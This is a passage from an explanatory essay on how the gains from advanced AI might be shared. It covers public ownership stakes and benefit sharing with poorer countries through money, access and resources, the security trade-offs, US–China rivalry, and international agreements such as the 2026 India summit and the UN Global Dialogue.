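A public stake of less than half may achieve most of the purpose of public ownership. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how advanced AI would have to be to pay for broad transfers. In its model, raising the public's share of the gains from a low level to 33% makes a large difference, and full nationalisation adds less. The paper also identifies a trade-off in opening AI markets to more competitors, which may be fairer and make the economy more resilient but can shrink the profits available for sharing.

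All three American proposals would pay Americans. A poor country could set up its own fund and buy shares in foreign AI companies, if it had the money. But the shares would be subject to another country's laws, and its government could freeze them. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. For a small country, foreign shares are still safer than foreign aid.

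### Sharing AI with poorer countries

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI across countries. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide the options into sharing resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money.

**Money** is the most flexible, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need. Companies could pay people directly, governments could give more aid, or both could pay into a global fund. Most of these would provide income that donors could cut off. The exception is a proposal for a public body that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people in many countries. If poor countries controlled that body, they would own capital and have shareholder votes, but if rich countries controlled it, the dividends would be another form of aid.

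**Access** is cheaper to provide but easy to withdraw. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. But a hospital that built its services around a cheap foreign model would struggle if the company raised the price or its government banned exports.

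*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the G7 countries create enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to AI, including computing power, data and models. Such guarantees would be better than access granted as a favour, but poor countries would still rely on the G7 to enforce promises against its own companies.

Nobody can take back a published model once someone has downloaded it, so a country could keep using its copy through any dispute, provided it had chips and electricity. But the copy would gradually fall behind newer models, which the developer might not publish.

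Sharing **resources** such as chips, data and training could let countries build their own AI. A government that owns a data centre has capital and can decide what to run there. But chips and engineers are of limited use without each other, so sharing only one may achieve little. Sharing resources is therefore the most promising of the three options for changing who holds power, but also the most expensive.

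#### AI for development

Some proposals start from what people in poorer countries need. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering prizes for AI that improves farming, schooling or healthcare, or promising in advance to buy successful products. Donors have used similar promises to encourage companies to develop vaccines. These incentives could save many lives regardless of who owns AI.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) goes further towards shared ownership. It proposes public AI infrastructure modelled on the Unified Payments Interface, India's public digital payments system. Countries would share open models and datasets in many languages, and India's public supercomputers could host the first hub. One existing example is N-ATLAS, an open Nigerian language model. A foreign company would find it hard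 to withdraw such public infrastructure, but it would be a modest asset compared with the data centres of the leading AI companies.

The Oxford initiative also published a broader plan in December 2025. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing money, transferring technology and the skills to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Money would raise incomes, and technology would make countries more independent. But stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities would leave the most powerful systems with the countries that already had them, and those countries would probably decide what counted as dangerous.

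### Security and rivalry

There are good reasons for such limits. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced AI could help governments spy on their citizens and help terrorists make biological weapons. More developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing, and that poor countries might suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond to an attack.

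Developers can reduce these risks by offering a model only through an online service, where they can watch for misuse and block dangerous requests. Future chips might include controls that restrict what their owners can do with them. But both safeguards work by letting someone other than the user limit or cut off the technology. If the rest of the world can withdraw a powerful model in an emergency, a country that uses it can't be guaranteed permanent access.

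This conflict is sharpest for the most capable systems and hardly arises when sharing money or a model that gives advice about crops. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting now with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and AI for development. These are sensible places to start, but of all the forms of sharing, they least threaten the present distribution of power.

The United States and China can each gain customers and allies by sharing AI with other countries, and American officials have promoted exports as a way to counter China. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes how the United States could use benefits to reward countries that join a coalition and accept its safety rules. Such a deal might make AI safer, and it could last longer than charity because it would rest on self-interest. But Washington could also use the benefits to punish members that disagreed with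 it, by withholding them.

American support has been small so far. The Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, approved about $8 million in financing for AI technologies between January 2020 and September 2023.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect the rivalry to make poorer countries more dependent on one side or the other. They point to agreements on genetic resources, under which countries that supply samples for medical research are supposed to share in the benefits but usually don't. They are more hopeful about countries with bargaining power. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might be able to demand the means to develop AI locally as well as access to American models. Malawi has no such leverage alone but might have some as part of a regional group.

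#### What governments have agreed

India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, the first in its series held in a developing country. The Oxford initiative had hoped the final declaration would commit signatories to open models and shared datasets. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, but the initiatives it listed were voluntary.

UN members have made more progress on setting up places to discuss sharing the gains from AI than on agreeing what to share. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 committed them to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up the following year. Dennis and colleagues think the dialogue could be a good place to negotiate benefit sharing because poor countries would have seats there. But it has no fund to distribute and can't require any country to contribute to one.

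Even a specific promise might not produce much money. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and many have accepted that target. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it.
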